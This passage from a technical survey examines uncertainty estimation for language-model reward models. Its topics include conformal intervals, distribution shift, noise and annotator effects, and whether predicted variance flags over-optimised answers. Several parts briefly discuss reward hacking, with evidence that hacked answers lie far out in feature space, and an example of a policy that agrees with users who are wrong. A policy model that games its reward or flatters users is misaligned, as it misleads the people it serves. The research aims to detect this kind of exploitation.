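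The quantiles divide the rating scale into K segments that should each contain a rating with equal probability. For each calibration answer, Pan and colleagues find the smallest m for which the narrowest run of m neighbouring segments contains the actual rating. They sort these values of m, take the one at the rank that gives 90 per cent coverage, and use the narrowest run of that many segments as the interval for each new answer. With K = 20 and perfect quantiles, the run would have 18 segments. If the learned quantiles are too close together, the run can grow to at most 20 segments, so an interval never extends past the outermost quantiles.

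The paper's coverage theorem requires exchangeable data, and its proof also requires each longer run to contain the shorter ones. A second theorem gives approximately correct coverage for individual answers, but only with unlimited data, accurate quantiles and a single-peaked rating distribution.

Pan and colleagues ranked test answers by uncertainty and measured prediction errors on the most certain half. On HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, their method explained 54, 79 and 99 per cent of the variance in ratings. The best competing methods explained 53, 77 and 96 per cent, and a plain model tested on a random half explained 36, 56 and 85 per cent. These figures depend on prediction accuracy as well as the uncertainty ranking, and rescaling all the interval widths would not change them. Pan and colleagues do not report the coverage of their intervals. They also report no policy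 training, although they claim in the abstract that their method reduces reward hacking. They list a variational Bayesian last layer, a close relative of the Normal-Gamma layer, among their baselines but give no results for it.

### When the new answers come from a different distribution

A held-out set from the training source does not test how well a reward model transfers. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) measures transfer separately by training reward models on one preference domain and testing them on others, with no examples from the new domains. Conformal intervals have the same limitation because an optimised policy's answers are not exchangeable with the calibration answers.

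Tibshirani and colleagues measured how a shift in test inputs affects interval coverage, using 1,503 records of aircraft wing noise. Across 5,000 random splits, nominal 90 per cent intervals covered 90.2 per cent of ordinary test points. Coverage fell to 82.2 per cent when they resampled the test points to favour certain inputs.

Their remedy is to weight each calibration error by the likelihood ratio

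w(x) = density of x in the new data / density of x in the calibration data

and take a weighted percentile. The new point also gets a weight, which goes to an infinite error because its true error is unknown. With the true weights, coverage returned to 90.8 per cent. With weights from a classifier trained to tell the two sets of inputs apart, it was 91.0 per cent. The method assumes covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the distribution of labels for a given input does not. For reward models, this means that people would rate the same answer in the same way whichever policy wrote it.

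These weights are easier to obtain for language models. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the probability of each action under each candidate policy is known exactly. If the calibration answers came from the reference policy and the prompts have not changed, the weight is π(y|x)/π₀(y|x), which developers can compute from the two models' probabilities. When developers have to estimate the weights, the loss of coverage depends on the estimation error, as *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) shows.

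Even exact weights are of little use if a few calibration answers carry nearly all the weight. Tibshirani and colleagues use a common estimate of the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². For best-of-n, an answer that beats a fraction u of the reference policy's answers has weight n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the effective sample size is about (2n − 1)/n² of the calibration set. With 10,000 calibration answers, that is about 1,200 for best-of-16 and 39 for best-of-512. With only 1,000 calibration answers, a typical winner of best-of-512 would carry about a fifth of the total weight, so its 90 per cent interval would be infinitely wide.

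The problem is worse with reinforcement learning. If the log of the likelihood ratio is roughly normal, the effective fraction of the sample is exp(−2·KL). At a KL of 2 nats, 10,000 answers have an effective sample size of about 180, and at 5 nats it is less than one. The gold reward in Ono and colleagues' experiment peaked at around 100 nats.

*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) stresses that ordinary covariate shift assumes the new distribution is independent of the calibration data. This condition holds if the calibration labels influenced neither the reward model nor the policy. But if training uses the calibrated widths, as Pan and colleagues propose, the policy depends on the calibration labels. Prinster and colleagues note that using prediction intervals to choose a policy voids the intervals' coverage guarantee.

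*Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) calls this dependence feedback covariate shift and derives weights that restore coverage. It studies protein design, where a model fitted to known proteins proposes new ones. The weight for each training row depends on which inputs the process would have proposed if the new point had replaced that row. For a language model, computing these weights directly would mean retraining the reward model and the policy for every row and every candidate label.

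Prinster and colleagues instead cap the likelihood ratio between the optimised and reference policies. They use calibration data to find the highest cap that keeps the expected rate of a specified harm below a chosen limit. This controls how far the policy moves but does not provide an interval for each reward.

### Evidence from process reward models

A process reward model scores the intermediate steps of a solution, and developers often read its score as the probability that the final answer will be correct. This probability can be measured, unlike the reward behind a human preference. Park and colleagues measured it by having a language model continue each partial solution many times and recording how often the final answer was correct. They compared these success rates with the scores from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen process reward model.

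The scores were usually too high. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for six policies before and after recalibration. It covers MATH500, which resembles the reward model's training problems, and harder problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions.

| Policy | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.24 | <0.01 |
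| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.07 |

Before recalibration, the error for the two Qwen-2.5 and two R1 policies was more than twice as large on AIME as on MATH500, while the error for the two Llama-3 policies was similar on both sets. Park and colleagues conclude that overestimation is worse for weaker policies. The MATH500 results fit this, since the error was largest for the smallest Llama model. But on AIME, that model had the lowest ECE and R1-Qwen-7B, the most accurate policy, had the highest. A variant of ECE that weights every bin equally reverses that order, so on AIME the conclusion depends on the measure.

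Recalibration here meant replacing the output head with one that predicts quantiles of the success rate, and fine-tuning it on solutions to 500 training problems. Temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one constant before the logistic function, helped when a policy's scores were uniformly too high but generally failed on AIME, as did isotonic regression. Both methods apply the same correction to every problem with the same score, while the new head can also use the problem's content. The near-zero error for Llama-3.2-1B on AIME is easy to achieve, because that model solves only 0.4 per cent of the problems and a constant prediction of zero would do almost as well.

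The errors mattered when Park and colleagues used the scores to decide how many solutions to sample. Llama-3.2-1B solved 47.6 per cent of MATH500 with 64 samples per problem. The original scores were so optimistic that the system stopped after about one sample and solved only 22.8 per cent. With recalibrated scores, it solved 46.2 per cent using 64 per cent of the full sampling budget.

Part of this miscalibration is specific to process reward models, because the chance of finishing a solution depends on which policy continues it, and the reward model does not receive that information. An ordinary reward model avoids this problem because the quality of a finished answer does not depend on who wrote it. The failure of simple rescaling on harder problems is more likely to affect ordinary reward models too, because a factor fitted to familiar answers contains no information about errors on unfamiliar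 ones.

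## When the noise is not Gaussian or the labels are not independent

The Normal-Gamma layer assumes that label noise is Gaussian, has the same variance on every row and is independent between rows. Preference data break all three assumptions. The Gaussian assumption matters least for the weights, because the central limit theorem makes the estimated weights nearly normal in large samples whatever the shape of the noise (Szpiro, Rice and Lumley, 2010, *Model-robust regression and a Bayesian "sandwich" estimator*). Unequal variances and dependent labels do more damage, and more data of the same kind does not remove it.

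### Unequal noise

Raters agree about some answers more than others, and may give nearly the same marks to a worked sum but very different marks to a poem. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes significant disagreement even between labellers who understood the task the same way, especially over pairs of similar outputs.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 on 90 per cent of items and 2.0 on the other 10 per cent. With plenty of data, the layer's single noise estimate settles at the average variance, 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.625, which is a standard deviation of 0.79. The nominal 95 per cent interval for a new label then extends 1.55 points either side of the prediction. It covers 99.8 per cent of labels on the quiet items and 56 per cent on the noisy ones, or 95.4 per cent overall.

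The model would therefore pass an overall coverage test. But if the policy moves to an even mix of the two kinds of item, coverage falls to 78 per cent. Checking coverage separately for each kind of prompt reveals the problem early. Among 1,000 held-out labels, about 100 belong to noisy items, and only about 56 of those fall inside their intervals instead of the expected 95.

If the developer knows the relative noise levels, they can multiply each row's features and label by √v, which gives that row v times the usual precision and keeps the conjugate formulas valid. Here the noisy rows get v = 1/16. The intervals become ±0.98 for the less noisy items and ±3.92 for the noisy ones, and they cover 95 per cent of labels for any mix of the two. If both kinds of item have similar features, weighting the rows also cuts the variance of the estimated regression weights by 56 per cent compared with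 the unweighted fit. Usually the developer has to estimate the noise levels, from repeated ratings or with a mean-variance head. If the noise levels are learned jointly with the regression weights, the posterior no longer has a closed form.

### The sandwich covariance

Unequal noise also distorts the epistemic scale. In the earlier variation on the two-feature example, all the prose labels agreed and the three code labels were far apart, but the layer still reported 0.05 for prose and 0.25 for code. The sandwich covariance replaces the pooled noise estimate with each row's own squared residual eᵢ²:

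Λₙ⁻¹ (Σ eᵢ² φᵢφᵢᵀ) Λₙ⁻¹

The sandwich estimator gets its name from the two identical outer matrices, the "bread" around the "meat". In the example, it gives 0.001 for prose and 1.21 for code. Three residuals are too few for an accurate figure, but 1.21 is much more realistic than 0.25.

Szpiro and colleagues tested the formula in simulations with one input and 400 or 800 rows. When the noise was unequal, ordinary 95 per cent intervals for the slope covered the true value about 86 per cent of the time, and sandwich intervals about 95 per cent. A Bayesian version, which let the mean and the noise vary smoothly with the input, did about as well but required simulation to compute. Li and Rice (2022) derive another Bayesian counterpart in *A Bayesian 'sandwich' for variance estimation*, which applies to many kinds of regression provided the outcomes are independent.

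The sandwich is dangerous for reward models because it gives zero uncertainty in any direction with no training data, where its middle matrix is zero. The ordinary posterior keeps the prior width there. Adding (bₙ/aₙ)Λ₀ to the middle matrix restores that width, and when the noise variance is the same for every example, the result matches the ordinary posterior covariance.

The sandwich also describes uncertainty about the best linear approximation to the rewards, which may still be poor. Szpiro and colleagues cite David Freedman's warning against computing robust standard errors for a parameter with no clear meaning, and recommend their method only when the data have a dominant linear trend.

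### When unequal noise favours the wrong model

Unequal noise can also mislead a developer who chooses between models by marginal likelihood. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) showed this with normal-inverse-gamma priors in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. A coin toss decided how each row of their data was generated. On heads, every feature and the label were exactly zero. On tails, the features were independent standard normal draws, and the label was 0.1 times the sum of the first four features plus Gaussian noise with variance 1/20.

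The candidate models used the first p features, with p from 0 to 50. The model with p = 4 contained the true regression function, so its only false assumption was that all rows had equal noise. In a control experiment, all rows followed the tails rule with noise variance 1/40, which kept the average noise the same.

Bayesian model averaging worked very well in the control. With the zero rows included, the posterior shifted toward larger and larger models as the data accumulated. Over the first 100 rows, its average squared-error risk was about three times that of the best model, and its predicted errors were smaller than its actual errors. It recovered only with far more data, and took longer when there were 100 candidate features. Ridge regression on all 50 features, the calculation a Bayesian linear head performs, failed in a similar way.

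The zero rows cause trouble even though they lie exactly on the true regression line, and the predictive variance, (bₙ/aₙ)(1 + h), suggests why. The leverage h is zero at φ = 0 and positive elsewhere, so a model with many superfluous features can imitate unequal noise by combining a small noise estimate with high leverage on the other rows. Its predictive distribution can then get a better log score than the best single model with equal noise, an effect that Grünwald and van Ommen call hypercompression. The marginal likelihood is therefore high even though the predicted means are poor.

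They call their own test "evilly chosen" and leave open whether real data cause the same failure. Rows close to zero, rather than exactly zero, had the same effect on a smaller scale. A preference data set with thousands of near-identical refusals, all with the same rating, might have a similar structure, since points with many near-copies have low leverage.

### A learning rate on the likelihood

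Their repair raises the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate, before combining it with the prior. The posterior stays in the Normal-Gamma family:

Λ = Λ₀ + ηΦᵀΦ

m = Λ⁻¹(Λ₀m₀ + ηΦᵀy)

a = a₀ + ηn/2

b = b₀ + ½(ηyᵀy + m₀ᵀΛ₀m₀ − mᵀΛm)

With η = 0.5, each label counts as half a label. Grünwald and van Ommen choose η with SafeBayes, which goes through the rows in order. For each candidate η, it computes the posterior from the earlier rows, then the log loss on the next label, averaged over models (weights and a noise variance) drawn from that posterior. It picks the η with the lowest total loss. Because SafeBayes takes the logarithm before averaging, each poor model adds to the loss, whereas the marginal likelihood averages the predictions first and can give a good score to a mixture of poor models.

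In the model-averaging test with zero rows, SafeBayes quickly found the right model size. It needed about twice as much data as in the control, which is expected because half the rows carry little information. Choosing η by marginal likelihood failed in the ridge experiment.

*A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) tested SafeBayes and three other methods on regressions with four coefficients. In the most severe case of unequal noise, the standard deviation was 0.01, 0.10 or 1, depending on one input. The heaviest-tailed case used Student-t noise with 3 degrees of freedom. The table shows how often nominal 95 per cent regions contained the true coefficients.

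| How the method chooses η | Unequal noise, 100 rows | Unequal noise, 400 rows | Heavy tails, 100 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrating coverage on resampled data | 98% | 95% | 97% |
| SafeBayes | 87% | 84% | 97% |
| Matching expected information gain | 80% | 81% | 96% |
| Matching the spread of a bootstrap | 38% | 69% | 81% |

The calibration method resamples the data many times and adjusts η until 95 per cent of the resulting regions contain the original estimate. It was the most reliable method, but it requires many refits. Even a well-chosen η widens the posterior by about the same factor in every direction where data are plentiful. In the two-feature variation, the prose width is too large and the code width is too small, so no single η can correct both.

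Some popular checks cannot use the data to choose η. Le (2026), in *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?*, studied a method that compares the observed data with data simulated from the fitted model. For Gaussian linear regression with unknown noise and a standard uninformative prior, the result depends only on η and the numbers of rows and features. The check therefore selects the same η for every dataset with the same dimensions, usually the smallest candidate value. In Le's experiments, the resulting 90 per cent predictive intervals were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as those from held-out selection.

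Changing the learning rate η does not fix intervals for new labels either. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) proved in *Predictive performance of power posteriors* that η barely changes the predictive distribution in moderate to large samples. In the unequal-noise example, the pooled noise stays at 0.79 whatever η is. Held-out scores on familiar answers are also a poor guide to η, because label noise hides most of the change in the epistemic scale. The learning rate has no effect in directions with no data.

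### Ratings with a floor and a ceiling

Ratings from 1 to 5 cannot have Gaussian noise with the same variance at every mean. The variance of a rating with mean μ is at most (μ − 1)(5 − μ), so its standard deviation can reach 2 at a mean of 3 but only 0.62 at a mean of 4.9. If the layer's estimated noise standard deviation is 0.8, a two-standard-deviation interval around a predicted rating of 4.8 extends to 6.4.

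The ceiling also hides differences in quality, because good and excellent answers both get a 5. A linear model fitted to these ratings underestimates differences near the top, but it can still predict a rating off the scale, such as 7, when the features are extreme enough. Warning signs include many labels at 1 or 5, residuals that vary less near the ends of the scale, and predictions outside the scale.

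An ordinal model treats the rating as a coarse reading of an unbounded reward. It has four increasing thresholds c₁ to c₄, and

P(y ≤ k) = σ(c_k − wᵀφ)

for k from 1 to 4, where σ is again the logistic function. If c₄ = 3, an answer with a reward of 3 has a 50 per cent chance of a top rating, and one with a reward of 5 has an 88 per cent chance. The thresholds need not be evenly spaced, so the steps on the scale can differ in size. The posterior has no closed form, but the Laplace approximation works as it does for comparisons, with the thresholds as extra parameters.

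### Outliers

On a five-point scale, an error can change a label by at most 4 points, but scores from another model have no such limit. Suppose the software records one of the three code labels in the original two-feature example as 11.33 instead of 1.33. The code weight rises from 1.00 to 3.50, and the predicted reward at (1, 3) rises from 3.99 to 11.49. The noise estimate doubles, which raises the epistemic scale for code from 0.25 to 0.51, but the weight has moved by about five times the larger value.

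A Student-t likelihood limits the damage. It gives each row its own noise precision τuᵢ, where uᵢ has a Gamma(ν/2, ν/2) prior and ν is the degrees of freedom. If rᵢ is the residual in units of the noise scale, the expected value of uᵢ is

(ν + 1) / (ν + rᵢ²)

With ν = 4, a row with a residual of 1 has a weight of 1, and a row with a residual of 10 has a weight of 0.05. The joint posterior has no closed form, but the weighted conjugate formulas apply when the values of uᵢ are fixed. Software can therefore alternate between updating the row weights and refitting the layer.

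The layer's own Student-t predictive distribution gives no such protection, because its heavy tails reflect only uncertainty about the shared τ.

Moderately heavy tails matter mainly for intervals with very high nominal coverage. If the noise follows a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, a nominal 95 per cent Gaussian interval with the correct standard deviation covers 95.7 per cent of labels. The corresponding 99.9 per cent interval misses 1.1 per cent of labels instead of 0.1 per cent.

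A very low rating for an answer with a very high predicted reward may be a mistake or early evidence of over-optimisation. A Student-t likelihood downweights the rating in both cases, so it is safer to have someone else rate the answer before relying on the smaller weight.

### Labels that share a prompt

Suppose every prompt has four ratings and the noise in any two of them has correlation 0.3, perhaps because the prompt is ambiguous. The variance of the average rating is then 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9 times what the independence assumption implies. A nominal 95 per cent interval for that average covers the true value only about 84 per cent of the time. *GYROval* (2026) gives the general formula, known as Kish's design effect, as 1 + ρ(m − 1) for m labels per group with correlation ρ.

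The factor of 1.9 applies to quantities that are constant within a prompt, such as the weight on a feature that depends only on the prompt. For a weight considered alone, the factor is 1 + 3 × 0.3 × ρ_φ, where ρ_φ is the correlation of that weight's feature between answers to the same prompt. If the feature averages zero within every prompt, ρ_φ is −1/3 and the factor is 0.7, so the interval is too wide. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning mostly compare answers to the same prompt, so noise shared within a prompt does less harm in those uses.

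Correlations of this size occur in related data. Miller (2024) compared standard errors with and without a correction for grouped test questions in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. The corrected standard error was 1.10 times as large on one reading test, 3.05 times on another, and 1.88 times on a mathematics test with each problem in ten languages. The mathematics result implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same problem.

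Turning rankings into pairwise comparisons creates another kind of dependence. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that each prompt had between 4 and 9 labelled answers for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences. Nine answers yield 36 pairs, but they contain far less information than 36 separate judgements. If each of K answers has a numerical score with independent noise, treating all the score differences as independent overstates the information by a factor of K/2. With nine answers, the uncertainty intervals are too narrow by a factor of 2.1.

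*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that comparisons from the same prompt made the reward model overfit when they were shuffled separately into the data, so InstructGPT averaged the loss over each prompt's pairs. Averaging counts each prompt as a single comparison, which understates the evidence for a posterior. For numerical scores, weighting each pair by 2/K, where K is the number of responses to the prompt, gives the correct posterior widths.

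For ratings, a cluster effect models the dependence directly by adding an unknown offset for each prompt:

y = wᵀφ + u_prompt + ε

If the offsets have a Gaussian prior with precision κτ, they act like extra weights and the posterior stays Normal-Gamma. A correlation of 0.3 corresponds to κ = 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.33. With this κ and four ratings per prompt, the developer can get the same posterior for w without storing the offsets, by subtracting 39 per cent of each prompt's average features and average label from its rows and then using the ordinary formulas. The developer can choose κ by marginal likelihood.

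### Annotators who disagree consistently

Labels from the same annotator are also correlated. An annotator who scores every answer high adds a constant that cancels when two answers are compared, but a preference for long answers does not cancel. If the weight on length varies between annotators with a standard deviation of 1, and 20 annotators supply the data, the standard error of the average weight is at least 0.22. But the layer's reported uncertainty would keep shrinking as those 20 people produced more labels.

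A clustered sandwich estimator sums each annotator's vectors eᵢφᵢ before forming the middle matrix, so it allows for any dependence within an annotator's labels. But it needs many annotators. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups, and reports that with 11 to 20 groups, tests with a nominal false-positive rate of 5 per cent have an actual rate of 8 to 12 per cent. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also reports that such corrections fail in small samples. With 20 annotators and 4,096 features, the middle matrix has rank at most 20, so the estimated uncertainty has zero width in most directions.

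Annotators may also split into camps. If half of them rate blunt answers 5 and the other half rate them 1, the layer predicts 3, a rating nobody gave, and its epistemic interval narrows around that value. The residuals for blunt answers have two peaks, and each annotator's residuals mostly have the same sign. If the developer knows each annotator's camp, they can give the camps different weights and keep the closed form by adding a second copy of φ, multiplied by +1 for one camp and −1 for the other. Otherwise, the developer needs a mixture model, which has no closed form.

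Anonymous comparisons make it harder to find groups with opposing preferences, because an even split between two groups looks the same as general indifference. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) showed that pairwise choices cannot identify correlations between people's preferences for different answers, but choices of the best of three answers can.

### Annotators who differ in reliability

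In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) assume that annotators share one reward function but follow it with different reliability. For an annotator with characteristics x, such as age and familiarity with language models, the probability of preferring the first answer is

P = σ(s(x) · wᵀz)

where z is the difference between the answers' features and s(x) is a linear function with unknown coefficients γ. If s(x) is 1 for everyone, this is the Bradley-Terry model. At zero the annotator chooses at random, and below zero the annotator tends to prefer the worse answer. One term of s(x) has a fixed coefficient, because otherwise doubling s and halving w would leave every probability unchanged.

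The loss is convex in w for fixed γ and in γ for fixed w, but not in both together, so the algorithm alternates between gradient steps for each. Given a good enough starting point and other conditions, Liu and colleagues prove that the estimates become normal in large samples. The variance of a reward is φᵀJ⁻¹φ/n, with

J = I_ww − I_wγ I_γγ⁻¹ I_γw

The matrices I are blocks of the average second derivatives of the loss. The subtracted term is the information about w lost by also estimating reliability, so it widens the intervals. In simulations with three reward features and 200 to 600 comparisons, nominal 95 per cent intervals covered the true reward 91.7 to 95.3 per cent of the time.

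Liu and colleagues then used 2,048 last-layer features to fit the model to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a data set with ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries. They found higher reliability among people somewhat familiar with language models and lower reliability among those unsure whether they had used one directly.

The intervals for these effects are probably much too narrow. The theory assumes independent comparisons, but each person supplied an average of about 28, and pairs from the same prompt reuse the same ratings. If each person's contributions to the estimate had a correlation of 0.2 with one another, the correct intervals would be more than twice as wide, and the small effect of fluent English (0.004 to 0.014) would no longer be clearly above zero. Even with independent pairs, an interval as narrow as the one for gender (0.050 to 0.057) would require typical reward differences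 of at least 7 points, but the two differences printed as examples are 0.02 and 1.5.

The intervals for reward differences have the opposite problem. Liu and colleagues add the variances of the two rewards because the answers come from different language models. But both rewards depend on the same estimated weights, so the interval's width should be computed from φ₁ − φ₂. The model also cannot describe most camps, because s(x) can only stretch, shrink or reverse the whole reward. Two camps that agree about accuracy but disagree about bluntness, for example, need different weights.

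### Which repairs keep the closed form

| Repair | What it corrects | Closed form | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed row weights | Unequal noise | Yes | Needs relative noise levels |
| Learned input-dependent noise | Unequal noise | No | Needs enough data to learn the noise |
| Sandwich covariance | Epistemic widths under unequal noise | Yes, for the covariance | Zero width where there are no data, unless a prior term is added |
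| Clustered sandwich | Epistemic widths under dependence | Yes, for the covariance | Needs many groups |
| Cluster effects | Offsets shared by a group | Yes, for fixed κ | Misses differences in taste |
| Student-t likelihood | Outliers | No, but each refit has one | Discounts surprising labels that are correct |
| Ordinal likelihood | Bounded ratings | No | Needs an approximation |
| Learning rate | Overconfident posteriors | Yes, for fixed η | Nearly the same factor in all well-covered directions |

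A single conjugate fit can include both row weights and cluster effects, which makes them a good first choice for ratings. The developer has to set the noise levels and κ beforehand, and the reported variance leaves out uncertainty about those settings.

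## What the variance detects and misses when the data shift

When a policy's answers change, predicted rewards can go wrong for several reasons, and the layer's variance responds to only one of them. Let r* be an answer's true reward, and let w* be the weights that best fit the true rewards over the training distribution. The error in the predicted reward then has two parts:

mₙᵀφ − r* = (mₙ − w*)ᵀφ + (w*ᵀφ − r*)

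The first part exists because a finite set of labels does not determine w* exactly, and the epistemic variance (bₙ/aₙ)h describes this part. The second part would remain even with unlimited labels. The layer treats it as noise with the same variance for every answer, so on answers unlike those in training, it can be far larger than the layer's estimate.

The first part grows when features move in directions the training data barely covered. The second can grow when the extractor gives new text the same features as familiar text, when familiar features come to indicate a different quality, or when the true reward is not linear in the features.

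### Features that move in a new direction

Suppose the extractor has a feature for mathematical notation, no training answer contains any, and the policy starts to write equations. With Λ₀ = λI, moving an ordinary answer a distance c in a direction absent from the training answers adds c²/λ to its leverage. More labels on ordinary answers do not reduce this term, so with λ = 1, c = 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.5, the epistemic scale remains at least 0.5.

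*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) shows that in Bayesian linear regression the predicted reward does not change if the prior mean is zero. This does not hold for networks that are Bayesian in every layer. One such network classified 44 per cent of heavily pixelated images correctly, against 69 per cent for the same network trained conventionally, although the Bayesian version was over 5 percentage points more accurate on normal images.

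Izmailov and colleagues explain the failure with pictures of handwritten digits. The corner pixels are always black, so the weights on them keep their prior distribution. If a test image has noise in the corners, the network multiplies that noise by random weights and passes the result to the next layer. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights sets these weights to about zero. In a linear model, the random weights average out to the prior mean, so only the variance changes.

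This is a reason to set m₀ = 0 instead of centring the prior on the reward model's original head. That head's weights are arbitrary in directions without data, and centring the prior on them would carry them into the predictions.

Izmailov and colleagues also propose a prior with very little variance in directions where the training inputs hardly vary. It made their Bayesian networks more accurate on corrupted images, but it would be a poor choice for a reward model's last layer. When m₀ = 0, the predicted reward doesn't need protection against shifts in those directions, and the prior would remove the extra predictive variance that signals an unfamiliar answer.

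Optimisation creates little pressure to move in a direction with no data, because the predicted reward does not rise there. Weakly covered directions are more dangerous. Let s be the sum of the squared training features in one direction, and suppose its true weight is zero. Label noise then gives the estimated weight a standard deviation of √s/(s + λ) times the noise standard deviation. This is zero at s = 0 and highest at s = λ, where the data and the prior have equal influence on the estimate. Leverage is also high there, so the variance detects this kind of error.

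There is some evidence that over-optimised answers do move in new directions, but it depends on the features. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained reward models with an information bottleneck, which penalises features for carrying information that does not help predict preferences. They then measured each answer's Mahalanobis distance,

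D = √((φ − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(φ − μ))

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the features of the starting policy's answers. This is closely related to leverage. If μ and Σ came from the n training answers instead, the leverage in a model with an intercept and a flat prior would be (1 + D²)/n.

Across four language models and 15 data sets, answers that GPT-4 labelled as reward-hacked lay much further out than normal ones. But Miao and colleagues did not see this pattern in standard reward models. An earlier paper on the method, *InfoRM* (2024), reports that outliers among a standard reward model's features were not necessarily over-optimised answers. High leverage in a standard reward model may therefore mean only that an answer is unusual.

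### New text with familiar features

If the extractor gives a new answer the same φ as a training answer, the two get the same score, leverage and interval. For example, a reward model may have a feature for citations but none that separates real citations from invented ones. An answer full of invented sources then looks like the well-sourced answers in the training data, and its interval is just as narrow.

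van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, studied this problem, known as feature collapse, in image classifiers. They trained networks on photographs of objects and animals, then checked whether the uncertainty was higher for pictures of house numbers. One method classified 93.6 per cent of the familiar images correctly, but the probability that it was more uncertain about a random house number than about a random familiar image was 0.498, no better than chance. A second method reached 0.876.

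Both probabilities rose to about 0.96 when the extractor had to preserve distances approximately:

L₁ · dist(x, x′) ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · dist(x, x′)

The lower bound stops the network from mapping distant inputs to the same features, and the upper bound stops small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features. The constrained networks also had a different architecture, which may account for some of the improvement.

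This remedy would be hard to apply to a reward model. The constraint must be in place during training, so developers cannot add it to a finished network. It also needs a meaningful distance between inputs, which is hard to define for text because a single word such as "not" can reverse the quality of an answer.

Collapse results partly from the training objective. The methods that van Amersfoort and colleagues studied train features with a version of the marginal likelihood, which penalizes the determinant of the covariance between training points. The network can reduce this penalty by making the features of different inputs collinear. The Bradley-Terry loss has no such penalty, but it does not push the network to keep distinctions that the preference labels do not require.

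### Tests with gaps in the training data

Ober and Rasmussen provide more direct evidence from gap tests on neural linear models, in which they held out a band of inputs from training. They trained some versions of the model by maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation before fitting the Bayesian layer, and trained the features of others by marginal likelihood under a normal-inverse-gamma prior.

The versions with MAP-trained features failed badly on some data sets. On ship-engine data, their average log likelihood inside the gap was −7.4 with one hidden layer and −41.7 with two, while the four normal-inverse-gamma versions scored between −1.2 and −5.8. Without a gap, all six scored between 6.3 and 8.6. On building-energy data, the two-layer MAP version scored −5.9 and the normal-inverse-gamma versions about −4. But on concrete data, the two-layer MAP version scored slightly better than all four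 normal-inverse-gamma versions.

The better results also required careful tuning. When Ober and Rasmussen used reasonable guesses for the settings instead of searching for good ones, every two-layer version did significantly worse on at least one standard data set. The failures are more relevant to reward models, because a Bayesian layer added to a finished reward model is fitted after the network is trained, as in the MAP versions.

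Log likelihood measures uncertainty only indirectly, because it also depends on how accurate the predictions are. Thakur, Lorsung and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks*, show two models with almost the same test log likelihood, only one of which is more uncertain inside the gap than outside it. They therefore measured epistemic uncertainty directly. The table shows how it and the neural linear model's prediction error changed from outside to inside six gaps.

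| Input with a gap | Uncertainty, neural linear model | Uncertainty, ensemble of networks | Error, neural linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yachts: speed relative to length | +24.1% | +26.7% | +11% |
| Concrete: cement | −5.9% | +120.7% | +32% |
| Concrete: superplasticiser | +4.5% | +163.3% | +84% |
| Boston housing: rooms | −7.5% | −5.6% | +6% |
| Boston housing: lower-status residents | −5.8% | +18.8% | +7% |
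| Boston housing: pupils per teacher | −3.8% | +39.8% | −1% |

The clearest failures are on the concrete dataset, where the errors grew substantially but the reported uncertainty hardly changed. The housing results are less of a concern because the model was about as accurate inside those gaps as outside them. *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Lorsung, 2021) also concludes that neural linear models can drastically underestimate uncertainty where data are scarce, but this thesis grew out of the same project, so it is not independent confirmation.

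Thakur and colleagues attribute the low predictive uncertainty in a gap in the training data to the features the network learns. Features that vary inside the gap need larger network weights, which the training penalty discourages, and they do not improve the fit to the training data. Training therefore tends to produce features that are almost flat or predictable across the gap. Every weighted sum of these features behaves in much the same way there, so uncertainty about the regression weights produces little uncertainty about the prediction. Without the penalty, the features depend on the random initialization, and in their tests few initializations gave useful features.

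The proposed solution trains several linear heads on the shared features and penalises heads whose predictions change in the same direction as each other when the input changes. It then discards these heads and fits a Bayesian layer as usual. With this method, uncertainty rose by 56 per cent in the cement gap and 416 per cent in the superplasticiser gap. The networks tested were small, and the method would require retraining the reward model's feature extractor.

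### Familiar features with a different quality

The relation between features and quality can also change while the features stay the same. Raters may adopt new standards. Optimisation can also cause the change, even when standards stay fixed, because many different answers share the same features and the policy changes how common each one is.

Suppose that users state a belief in every prompt and are right half the time. One feature records whether an answer agrees with the user, but none records whether the user is right. Agreeing with a user who is right has a true reward of 1, and agreeing with one who is wrong has a true reward of −1. The reference policy agrees with every user who is right and with one in nine of those who are wrong. So 90 per cent of its agreeing answers are correct, and the average reward of its agreeing answers is 0.8.

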